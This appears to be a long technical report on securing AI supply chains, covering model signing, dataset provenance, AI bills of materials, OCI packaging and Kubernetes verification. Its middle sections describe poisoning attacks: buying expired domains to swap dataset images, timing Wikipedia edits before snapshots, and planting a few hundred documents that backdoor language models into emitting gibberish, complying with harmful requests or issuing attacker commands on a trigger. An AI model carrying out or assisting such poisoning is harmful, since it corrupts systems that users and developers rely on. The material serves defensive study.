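CoSAI expects organisations to adopt signing in stages, which it calls maturity levels:

- **Level 1, basic artifact integrity.** The producer signs the model as a set of files, without any claim about how it was made. The insurer could confirm that the laboratory released these exact weights.
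- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also connect a model to the ones it came from. The company that fine-tuned the model on insurance claims would refer in its own signed record to the laboratory's signed model, and the insurer could follow the link back.
- **Level 3, structured attestations and policy integration.** Signed records describe the training data, the process and the test results in a form that software can read. The insurer could automatically block any model trained on a dataset that it had banned.

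The released OMS tool provides level 1. It signs a list of files, but the list doesn't include where the weights came from. Maruseac and colleagues included a section for extra fields in the format but said that support for it would come later. CoSAI likewise describes signed provenance as an aim for future releases.

Reaching the higher levels also depends on other people, since a volunteer who quantizes a model without signing the result breaks the chain. CoSAI acknowledges that suppliers will be at different levels and recommends fallback rules that keep whatever checks are still possible. Those rules need care, because an attacker who strips a signature could make a supplier that signs its models look like one that never does.

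### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has adopted OMS most extensively. Its announcement, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, reports that it has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Signed models have a badge on their web pages, and NGC's command-line tool can list the models that have a signed version. The announcement doesn't give the number of signed models.

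NVIDIA signs with a certificate and tells users to download it from NGC, the service that also supplies the model and the signature. Someone who took over NGC could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or obtained it elsewhere, would notice the switch.

NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify the copy with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check proves that NVIDIA released it, but not that the weights match the ones Meta published. NVIDIA also signs just before publication, so the signature wouldn't reveal changes made between training and signing.

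Google has tried a different approach on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. In the prototype, a publisher uploads a model as usual and Kaggle automatically signs it under the uploader's Kaggle identity, with each signing recorded in Sigstore's log. Kaggle then checks the signature, displays the result and stores the signature beside the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states at one point that OMS is integrated into Kaggle, but elsewhere it describes the work as an experiment, and Pearcy also called it a prototype in July 2025.

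This method requires almost no effort from publishers, which matters given how few signed anything on Hugging Face in 2023. It also makes users depend on the hub again, because Kaggle both vouches for the uploader's identity and makes the signature. An intruder with enough control over Kaggle could sign altered models in anyone's name, although the log would contain the evidence. A thief with a publisher's password could upload a model and have it signed.

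Even with signing, users would have to read the name carefully to tell whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, although OpenSSF writes that they would no longer have to guess. If Hugging Face had offered automatic signing in 2023, Mithril's misspelled "EleuterAI" account would have received a valid signature and the same badge as other accounts.

The OMS team designed its library so that Hugging Face could build it in too, and in April 2025 Red Hat listed that integration among its hopes. Publishers don't have to wait for this, because model.sig is an ordinary file that can sit in the repository with the rest of the model. IBM distributes signatures with its Granite models this way. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect an IBM email identity confirmed by IBM's own login service, and warns them not to add, remove or modify any files before verifying the signature.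 It describes the feature as experimental and says it may change in ways that break existing uses.

Red Hat has added model signing to Trusted Artifact Signer, its commercial signing product, according to Red Hat's *Release Notes*. Securesign's *Model Transparency* describes an extended version of the OMS tool that can also print a model's digest without signing it and sign models stored in OCI registries.

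Most of this activity makes signatures available but doesn't require anyone to check them. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave users to enforce verification when they deploy a model. NVIDIA's customers can download and run a signed model without opening the signature file.

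## Datasets: poisoning, fixed hashes and signed records of training data

OMS signs a model after training, so its signature can't reveal tampering with the data the model learned from. Image datasets are especially exposed because many publishers distribute only links to the images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses with a caption for each. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and redistributing them could breach copyright or privacy rules. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to download each image from the site that hosts it, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list.

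### Buying expired domains

When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten popular datasets an attacker could control this way. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the dataset's publisher and later users see different content at the same address.

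An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or the same share of COYO-700M for $60 a year. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains that hosted 0.1% of its images.

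To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model that matches images with text. They left the captions unchanged because someone who buys a domain can't edit the published list. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as sexual content succeeded more than 90% of the time.

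The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the domains change hands. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

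Wikipedia has a different weakness, because language models usually train on its periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep the real figure lower. They recommended visiting articles in random order when creating a snapshot, or delaying its release while trusted moderators correct it. Publishing a digest of the snapshot wouldn't help, because the snapshot would already contain the malicious edit.

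### Why digests reject harmless changes

Digests help against split-view poisoning. The publisher hashes each image when compiling the list and includes the digest beside its address. The downloading program hashes whatever it receives and discards any image that doesn't match the digest. A new owner of the domain can't feasibly produce a different image with the same digest.

Website operators often resize images or save them in a more compact format, which changes the bytes and therefore the digest. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset from 2018 with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, almost all of them probably harmless.

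A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image because it gives similar outputs for images that look alike. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues advised against relying on perceptual hashes for security.

After researchers reported the problem, six of the datasets added SHA-256 digests: four from LAION and two from the Conceptual Captions series. The researchers also added an option to check digests to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. They wrote that this prevents the attack for anyone who uses the program, but it only works for people who turn the option on. Experience with older datasets suggests that many won't. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig published digests before the study, yet only one of the six most popular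 download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no digests.

A digest also reveals only changes made to an image after the digest was computed. Carlini and colleagues had numerical summaries of the original LAION-400M images but not the image files, so the dataset's digests probably come from a later copy. If someone had replaced an image before that copy was made, the replacement would now have a valid digest.

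Digests would at least show researchers whether they are using the same images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that many of LAION's links have died, so people who think they are testing on the same dataset probably have different parts of it. It also describes how, after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, artists on the site ArtStation tried to poison future training data by uploading images reading "NoAI". A dataset compiled after the protest could have included those images with correct digests, because nobody had swapped them.

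### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples even as models and their training sets grow. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled, which made larger models look safer because they train on more data.

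The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, which included only the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and to write normally otherwise.

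They measured the effect by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

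At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of that data, as an earlier study assumed, they would need to plant about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data they are trained on.

They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

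These results have limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger "low-stakes behaviors", and more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

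Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, even the largest agent reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

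The attack still sometimes worked when the poison made up 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers disabled a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used preference examples from the same Anthropic dataset, but their backdoor survived. The results may differ because the backdoors did different things. The preference examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor's effect of making it comply, but they contain little about operating a computer, which Hu and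 colleagues' backdoor involved. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary post-training will undo the effects of poisoned data.

If 250 such documents were on the web when the laboratory in the insurer's example collected its text, the signed dataset would include them. Once somebody discovered the bad documents, the digest would still identify which version of the dataset contained them, but people would also need to know which models were trained on that version.

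### Linking a dataset to a model

The in-toto statements that record how software was built can also record how a model was trained. The model's digest goes in the subject, and the datasets go among the inputs. For the laboratory's model, with invented digests and plain words in place of identifiers, part of the statement could look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
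  "subject": [
    { "name": "lab-model", "digest": { "sha256": "c41d7e90..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "cleaned-web-text", "digest": { "sha256": "58ab03f2..." } },
        { "name": "mixing-proportions", "digest": { "sha256": "e09c6614..." } },
        { "name": "training-code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "7d21b8ce..." } }
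      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A search for 58ab03f2 in a collection of such statements would find every model that lists the cleaned web text. In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025), an OMS developer, proposes extending OMS to datasets so that people can make this kind of search before they deploy a model. The search would miss models whose producers recorded nothing. It would also miss a model trained on only part of the dataset, because that part has a different digest.

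A more basic problem is that the laboratory writes the statement itself and could list a dataset it didn't use. Even an outsider who could afford to repeat the training might not get identical weights. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the laboratory's control over the record.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel's research laboratories. The system relies on special hardware to run each stage of the work in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't easily read or alter. The hardware can also sign a description of the software running inside.

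In the laboratory's case, Atlas would hash the web text before and after cleaning, then sign a record of both digests and the cleaning process. At the start of training, it would check the cleaned text against that record. When training ended, it would hash the weights and sign a second record, which would include the digest of the first record. The insurer could use these records to trace the weights back to the raw text. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, so that nobody can replace them unnoticed.

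Spoczynski and colleagues tried a prototype of Atlas on two fairly small jobs, fine-tuning the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, it slowed training by less than 8%. But large models train on many graphics processors at once, and the prototype did not fully protect these chips. It also did not yet support training spread across many machines. Later in 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two of Atlas's three authors, reported that current methods still had no efficient way to bind records of training data to the resulting models.

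*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for special hardware by having a third party do the training. A customer uploads a dataset, a model and settings to the third party's platform but can't run any code there. The platform trains the model, hashes the dataset and the result, and signs the record with its own key. The customer therefore can't name a dataset that the platform didn't use, as long as the platform's operator is honest and nobody has broken in. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

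Their prototype supports only TensorFlow and simple prediction tasks on tables and images. Frontier laboratories constantly write new training code and guard it closely, so they would be unlikely to accept these restrictions, but a company that trains a small model to sort insurance claims might. Neither system can detect whether the data was poisoned before it arrived.

### One training-data record, field by field

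*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for every stage from the training data to each answer a model gives. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. This one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

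The training-data record includes a hash tree like the one in Sigstore's log, with one entry for each document. Apart from labels for the record's type, its version and the name of the dataset, it has these fields:

| Field | Sharif's example | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the hash tree | a SHA-256 digest | Anyone with the whole dataset can recompute it. |
| Number of documents | 15 million | Anyone with the whole dataset can count them. |
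| Number of tokens | 1.2 trillion | Someone with the dataset can estimate it, but the record doesn't name the tokenizer. |
| Licences | all data licensed, three types of licence, date of audit | This rests on the producer's word, though an auditor could test a sample. |
| Screening for poison | "statistical outlier detection", date, no documents flagged | This rests on the producer's word, and the description is too vague for anyone to repeat the test. |
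| Time of signing | 15 March 2026 | This rests on the producer's word unless a timestamp authority confirms it. |
| Issuer and signature | the producer's signing service | Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature. |

Most outsiders don't have the dataset, so they can check only the signature and, if the producer cooperates, whether a particular document is in the tree. Proving that a document is in a tree of 15 million would take about 24 digests. Such a proof could help a publisher who suspects that a laboratory used an article without permission. But the laboratory hashes the text it trained on, which may have lost its headings and advertisements during cleaning, so the publisher's copy may give a different digest. The tree also doesn't provide a short proof that a document is absent.

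A valid signature doesn't show that a record's contents are accurate, as Sharif's example illustrates. The example lists 1.2 trillion tokens in 15 million documents, an average of 80,000 tokens per document, which is roughly the length of a novel. These figures are only placeholders, but a real signed record with the same implausible numbers would still pass verification.

The record for the model's weights contains the digest of the training-data record, and Sharif calls the result an unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence. The digest identifies the data record the producer chose, but it doesn't prove that training used that data. Unlike Atlas, the draft doesn't require protected hardware during training. Sharif also says the 250-document result applies to models of any size, although Souly and colleagues tested none above 13 billion parameters.

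### Bills of materials

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets, and a list that covers these is called an AI-BOM. An in-toto statement records what one process used and produced, while an AI-BOM can also record licences, intended uses and known limitations.

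In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) extended SPDX, also an international standard, to cover datasets and the intermediate products of training. They compared the new fields with the EU's AI Act and other rules, applied them to six industrial uses, and interviewed practitioners. This work suggests the format has the right fields, but producers still have to fill them in.

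Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, examined how much information is available to fill them. They took the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads and used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate a CycloneDX AI-BOM for each. The tool also gives a score out of 100 for completeness. For each of five categories, it computes

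S = (fields present / total fields) × W,

where W is the most points the category can earn. It then adds up the results and deducts a percentage if important fields are missing.

The average score was 54.3, and the best was only 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because every AI-BOM received 20 points for basic entries such as a serial number and the format version. Scores were lowest for information that normally comes from a model's description page, averaging under 20%. The AI-BOMs listed a licence for 73% of the models, a training dataset for 39%, and training settings for 25%.

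The score doesn't measure whether a filled-in dataset field is accurate. In most cases the model's publisher has only typed a dataset's name on a web page, which doesn't identify the version or show whether the publisher filtered the data before training. The tool may also have missed datasets described in ordinary prose, so 39% probably understates how many publishers disclosed something.

Many AI-BOMs are metadata without cryptographic verification. Sharif dismisses CycloneDX and SPDX on these grounds, but the formats don't prevent verification. AIBoMGen, for example, produces a signed CycloneDX file that includes SHA-256 digests of the dataset and the model, and anyone can check it with the platform's public key. Signing an AI-BOM generated from a Hugging Face page after training would prove only that the tool had copied the page, because the tool did not monitor the training.

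### Mixed, filtered, confidential and changing data

Training data rarely stays in one fixed file. A laboratory may combine dozens of sources, using some documents several times and others not at all. Digests of the sources don't show which documents were used or how often, so the laboratory also has to record the proportions of the sources and the random seed used to select documents. A list of the exact documents in training order would be more conclusive, but for a large model it could have billions of entries.

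Filtering a dataset changes its digest, much as quantizing a model invalidates its signature, and nothing in the cleaned text proves that it came from the original. Atlas handles this with a separate signed record for each step. An auditor who has the original text and the filtering program could also rerun the program and compare the results, provided that it always gives the same output.

Confidential data is harder to audit. The company that fine-tunes the model on insurance claims can't publish them, but it could publish a digest and let an auditor inspect the files in private. Publishing a separate digest for each short record would be risky. If a record contained only a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis, an outsider could hash likely combinations until one matched. Mixing a secret random number into each record before hashing prevents this. Atlas keeps the data inside protected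 hardware, so outsiders can check how the company processed it without seeing it. They still have to trust the hardware, and Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signs such as timing or power use) from their analysis.

A dataset that changes every day needs a digest for each version a model trains on. Version-control software such as LakeFS can track these versions inside a company, but Spoczynski and colleagues note that it doesn't let outside users verify them. Publishers also sometimes have to delete data. Vandendriessche and colleagues recall that researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B. Removing such material changes the dataset's digest, and nobody should keep the old version just so auditors can recompute its digest. Auditors could still check the remaining items against a signed list of them.

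### What laws and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document training data but not to hash or sign it. The makers of high-risk systems, which include systems that price life and health insurance, must prepare technical documentation for regulators. Where relevant, this documentation must describe the training datasets, including "their provenance, scope and main characteristics", and explain how the maker obtained, selected and cleaned the data. Article 15 also calls for measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

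Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", a duty that began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text. An outsider can learn from such a summary that a laboratory collected text from a certain site, but can't use it to check which version of a page the laboratory used.

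Sharif argues that his records would help companies comply with several articles of the Act, but some of those articles are only loosely related to the records. For example, he cites Article 12 as a reason to keep cryptographic evidence of a model's whole lifecycle, but that article requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically and doesn't cover the origin of training data.

California has a similar law for generative AI, in force since January 2026. Developers must post "a high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of their systems, including the sources or owners of the data and whether they cleaned or modified it. This law doesn't require digests either.

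In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding advice on securing the data that AI systems use. They recommended tracking where data comes from, checking it with cryptographic hashes and signing each trusted revision. They also discussed the expired-domain attack and advised people who compile datasets to publish a hash for each item they link to.

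## Storing models in container registries and checking them before they run

A signed model or training record protects a company only if the company checks the signature before the model runs. Kubernetes can already check container images automatically during admission control, the step at which a cluster decides whether to accept a new workload, and reject any image that lacks a valid signature. Engineers have begun to store models in the same registries as images so that the same tools can sign and check both.

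Companies also have more ordinary reasons to store models in container registries. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes companies that get their software from a registry with versions and access controls, but move their model weights with improvised scripts or by copying them manually between storage buckets. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a copying mistake can be expensive.

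### How a model becomes an OCI artifact

An OCI manifest records only the type, size and digest of each layer, so a layer can be a file of model weights instead of an archive from a container image. ModelPack is an open specification for packaging models this way. According to the CNCF, it joined the foundation on 13 May 2025 at the "sandbox" level for early projects. Its maintainers and contributors come from companies including Red Hat, Nutanix, Ant and Jozu.

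Suppose the laboratory in the insurer's example wants to package its four-file model. An engineer lists the weights and settings files in a short text file called a Modelfile, then runs a tool such as modctl. The tool hashes each file and writes a manifest. A simplified version might look like this, with plain words in place of the official type names:

```json
{
  "artifactType": "ModelPack model",
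  "config": {
    "mediaType": "model description",
    "digest": "sha256:71be04da...",
    "size": 301
  },
  "layers": [
    { "mediaType": "weights", "digest": "sha256:e6613fa8...", "size": 14500000000 },
    { "mediaType": "settings", "digest": "sha256:27e8c05d...", "size": 1480 },
    { "mediaType": "settings", "digest": "sha256:9a02b6f1...", "size": 4210 },
    { "mediaType": "settings", "digest": "sha256:40bd92c7...", "size": 9085000 }
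  ]
}
```

The four layers are the weights, the configuration file, the chat template and the tokenizer. Their digests match those in the OMS manifest for this model, because an uncompressed layer that holds one file has the same bytes as the file.

The ModelPack specification (2025) handles model files "as opaque binaries", so a pickle file that runs malicious commands can be packaged just like a harmless one.

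KitOps, a packaging tool that Jozu started, has its own format, the ModelKit. Ercan (2025), Jozu's chief technology officer, announced KitOps 1.0 in January 2025. A ModelKit can hold datasets, code and prompts as well as a model. According to KitOps' *ModelKit Overview*, the tool also supports ModelPack.

When a user pulls or unpacks a ModelKit, KitOps hashes every layer and stops if a digest differs from the one in the manifest. KitOps describes this as protection against tampering, but an attacker who controls the registry could also replace the manifest, so the user still needs a signature or a digest they already trust. Users can sign ModelKits with Cosign, but their own pipeline has to block unsigned packages.

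Docker developed a third format for Docker Model Runner, its tool for running models locally. Any OCI registry can store a model in Docker's format, but software written for ModelPack may not recognise the format's type names. Docker's packaging command can now also produce ModelPack artifacts, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026).

The same command can repackage an existing model with different settings, such as a longer context (the amount of text a model can process at once). The new package has a new manifest, so the original signature doesn't cover it. But if the weights haven't changed, their layer keeps its digest, so a user could look for that digest in the original publisher's signed manifest.

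### Signing the package with Notation

Notation needs no special support for models in this form, because it signs only the type, digest and size of a manifest. In an example from the Notary Project, the signed payload has fewer than 200 characters and identifies a manifest of 528 bytes. The laboratory's manifest would be somewhat larger and identify 14.5 GB of files, but the payload would be about the same length. Microsoft lists AI models, software inventories and Helm charts (packages of Kubernetes settings) among the artifacts that its customers can verify with the Notary Project's tools.

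The laboratory would still need a certificate, which has been an obstacle for small publishers. Cloud companies now sell services that manage certificates and keys for them. YiZha (2025), in *Simplify Image Signing and Verification with Notary Project and Trusted Signing*, recommended Microsoft's Trusted Signing, then in public preview, for models as well as images. The service, now called Artifact Signing, became generally available in January 2026, according to YiZha (2026), in *Simplifying Image Signing with Notary Project and Artifact Signing (GA)*.

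Microsoft's Artifact Signing service issues short-lived certificates to customers whose identity Microsoft has verified. A plug-in connects the service to Notation, and a timestamp keeps each signature valid after the certificate expires. Microsoft's *Sign container images by using Notation and Artifact Signing* tells verifiers to put a Microsoft root certificate in their trust store. The trust policy also has to name the publisher, because the same root covers the certificates of Microsoft's other customers.

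Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes further and signs images automatically, so developers don't need to install signing software. Since November 2025, its container registry, ECR, has been able to use the company's signing service, AWS Signer, whenever someone uploads an image (*Amazon ECR now supports managed container image signing*, 2025). AWS Signer first checks that the person or pipeline uploading the image has permission to sign. An administrator can set the signing rules for a whole registry.

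However, as with Kaggle's automatic signing, anyone who stole the right upload credentials would get a valid signature on an altered image. Signatures also last 135 months (more than 11 years) by default, according to AWS's *Streamline container image signatures with Amazon ECR managed signing*. An attacker could serve an outdated image for most of that time without its signature expiring, though customers can choose a shorter period.

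According to AWS's *Managed signing*, the automatic service signs only container images. A company that keeps packaged models in ECR may therefore have to sign them in a separate step. AWS has shown how to do this with AWS Signer for other OCI artifacts, such as software inventories.

### Do the objections to Notation hold?

The Coalition for Secure AI considered the Notary Project's tools for models but recommended OMS instead. It objected that Notary's approach doesn't scale to large models and that Notary requires integration with Docker and other tools, while most machine learning developers prefer to serve models "as self-contained entities".

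CoSAI doesn't explain its objection about scale. It makes the same objection to in-toto, although OMS stores its manifest as an in-toto statement. The objection isn't serious for Notation, which doesn't have to process the whole model each time someone signs it.

With either format, some program has to read and hash every byte of the model before the first signature. At an assumed 1 GB per second, that takes about 15 seconds for the laboratory's model and 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model. The OMS tool hashes the model when it signs. With ModelPack, the packaging tool hashes the model, and Notation then hashes only the small manifest.

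Notation is faster than the OMS tool when a second party signs. If the insurer's security team tests and approves a one-terabyte package, it can sign the manifest in seconds, whereas the OMS tool would hash the whole terabyte again. The team must make sure it signs the digest of the package it tested. The signature is also small. In a sample from Notary Project's *Announcing Notation v2.0.0-alpha.1*, the signature envelope is 2,378 bytes.

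On the user's side, Notation checks the signature and the manifest but doesn't read the weights. The program that downloads the layers has to hash them and reject any that don't match the manifest, as KitOps does. Once that program has written the files to disk, Notation can't compare them with the signed manifest. The OMS tool hashes the files on disk, so a user can repeat the check just before loading the model.

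CoSAI's objection has some force for very large single files. SHA-256 processes a file sequentially, so extra processor cores don't speed it up. OMS can split a file into 1 GB shards and hash them in parallel, while ModelPack records one digest per layer. A publisher can get a similar benefit by splitting the weights into several files before packaging them, and Qi and colleagues' example has two layers of weights. Packaging also creates another copy of the model to upload and store, whereas OMS adds only a small file to the existing folder.

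Notation is a separate program that communicates with registries directly, so its users don't need Docker, and CoSAI's objection about Docker is too broad. The objection still holds for people who download plain files from Hugging Face, because the stable version of Notation signs only OCI artifacts and those files have no OCI manifest to verify. CoSAI accepts that Notary's tools fit in well where a company already uses Docker or Kubernetes.

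The alpha of Notation 2 can sign plain files, but only one at a time, so the publisher of a 30-file model would have to make 30 signatures or combine the files in one archive. Separate signatures would let an attacker mix files from different releases, and an archive would force users to download every file even if they needed only a few. The publisher could instead sign a text file listing the digests, but users would then need another tool to compare the list with their files, a check that OMS already includes.

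| | Notation | OpenSSF Model Signing |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer signs | the type, digest and size of an OCI manifest (in the version 2 alpha, also the digest of a single file) | a list of the model's files and their digests |
| Signer's identity | a certificate that leads to a root in the verifier's trust store | a Sigstore login or workflow, a certificate chain, or a bare key |
| Public log | none | Rekor, for signatures made through Sigstore's public service |
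| Where the signature is stored | in the registry, linked to the package | in a file that usually sits beside the model |
| Checking part of a model | possible, because the downloading program can fetch and hash single layers | the format has separate digests, but the tool rejects a folder with missing files |
| Checking files already on disk | not for an unpacked model | yes |
| Maturity | version 1.3.2 is stable; signing of plain files is in alpha | the developers called version 1.0 stable, but still label the package "alpha" |

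A company can use both formats. The laboratory would sign its files with OMS and publish them on a hub. The insurer's pipeline would download the files, verify that signature, package them with model.sig, and sign the package with Notation. The Notation signature would show that the insurer had approved the package, and anyone who unpacked it could still check the laboratory's signature. If the pipeline didn't verify the laboratory's signature first, the insurer could put a valid signature on a model that somebody had altered on the hub.

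### Three tools that check signatures in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. When someone asks a cluster to start a pod, admission controllers can change or reject the request before the pod starts.

Ratify is a verification tool that joined the Notary Project in June 2025. It looks up the signatures on an image and can also check attached records, such as software inventories and vulnerability scans. The Notary Project describes Ratify plug-ins for both Notation and Cosign. Ratify can pass its results to Gatekeeper, a separate program that applies the cluster's policies. CNCF's *Announcing Ratify v1.4.0* (2025) describes a February 2025 release that added checks against certificate revocation lists. The Notary Project's *notaryproject/ratify v2.0.0-alpha.1* describes a rewrite with breaking changes, so companies that write their own plug-ins may have to adapt them.

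Installing Ratify doesn't necessarily block anything. Microsoft explains that its Kubernetes service rejects an image that fails verification only if the administrator has set the policy's effect to "Deny". AWS offers a similar choice between blocking and logging in its checking program for ECS, its own alternative to Kubernetes.

CNCF's *Policy as code* (2026) describes Kyverno as a policy engine made for Kubernetes. Kyverno can verify signatures and enforce other rules in the same policy, such as which registries a pod may use. ControlPlane's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026) recommends controls over the mode in which policies run, because anyone who can switch a rule from blocking to logging can disable it without deleting it. It also recommends using Kubernetes' built-in admission policies as an independent layer of enforcement.

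These tools can check a model before a pod starts if the pod's settings refer to the model as an OCI artifact. Kubernetes can mount such an artifact as a folder, called an image volume, so the model and the program that serves it can have separate packages and signatures. The feature entered alpha in Kubernetes 1.31 and beta in 1.33, and Qi and colleagues expected it to become stable in 1.36. Administrators have to write policies that cover volumes, because a rule that checks only a pod's container images would let an unsigned model through.

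Sigstore's Model Validation Operator instead checks OMS signatures on plain files. The administrator creates a resource that gives the model's path, its signature's path and the expected signer's identity. A developer then adds a particular label to the pod. When the request to create the pod arrives, the operator adds an init container, which must finish before the pod's main containers start. The init container runs the OMS tool on the model's folder. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

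The operator inserts the check at admission, but the hashing happens after the cluster has accepted the pod. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026) loosely calls this verification at admission time. Sigstore plans to add a true admission-time check and support for models packaged as OCI artifacts.

The label is a weak point because the operator ignores any pod without it. A developer who forgets the label, or an intruder who omits it, can start a pod with an unsigned model. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. Ayushi and Sharma combine the operator with Kyverno policies that block pods referring to unsigned models, which is safer than relying on each developer to add the label.

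Sigstore introduced the operator as an early proof of concept. It then supported only one validation resource in each namespace (a division of a cluster), so two teams with different models could not easily share a namespace. Sigstore's *Model Validation Operator* also warns that the software doesn't validate the resource's settings, so a mistyped path may go unnoticed until a pod fails to start. Red Hat now distributes a packaged version of the operator.

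### A signed image that downloads its weights

Suppose the insurer uses Kyverno to require its supplier's signature on the model-serving image. The image contains only the serving program, and the pod's settings tell that program which model to fetch from a hub:

```yaml
containers:
  - name: model-server
    image: registry.insurer.example/model-server@sha256:73c80393...
    args: ["--model", "claims-lab/claims-model-4bit"]
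```

When an engineer submits these settings, Kyverno finds the supplier's signature, verifies it and admits the pod. The machine that will run the pod downloads the image and compares each layer with the manifest. The serving program then starts, reads the model's name, and downloads the latest weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template from the hub. Kyverno has no part in this download, and it treated the model's name in the request only as text.

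| What the pod uses | What checks it | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program and its libraries | the supplier's signature at admission, and layer digests during download | extra packages that the program installs when it starts |
| Model name in the pod's settings | nothing, unless a policy lists the permitted models | anyone who can edit the deployment |
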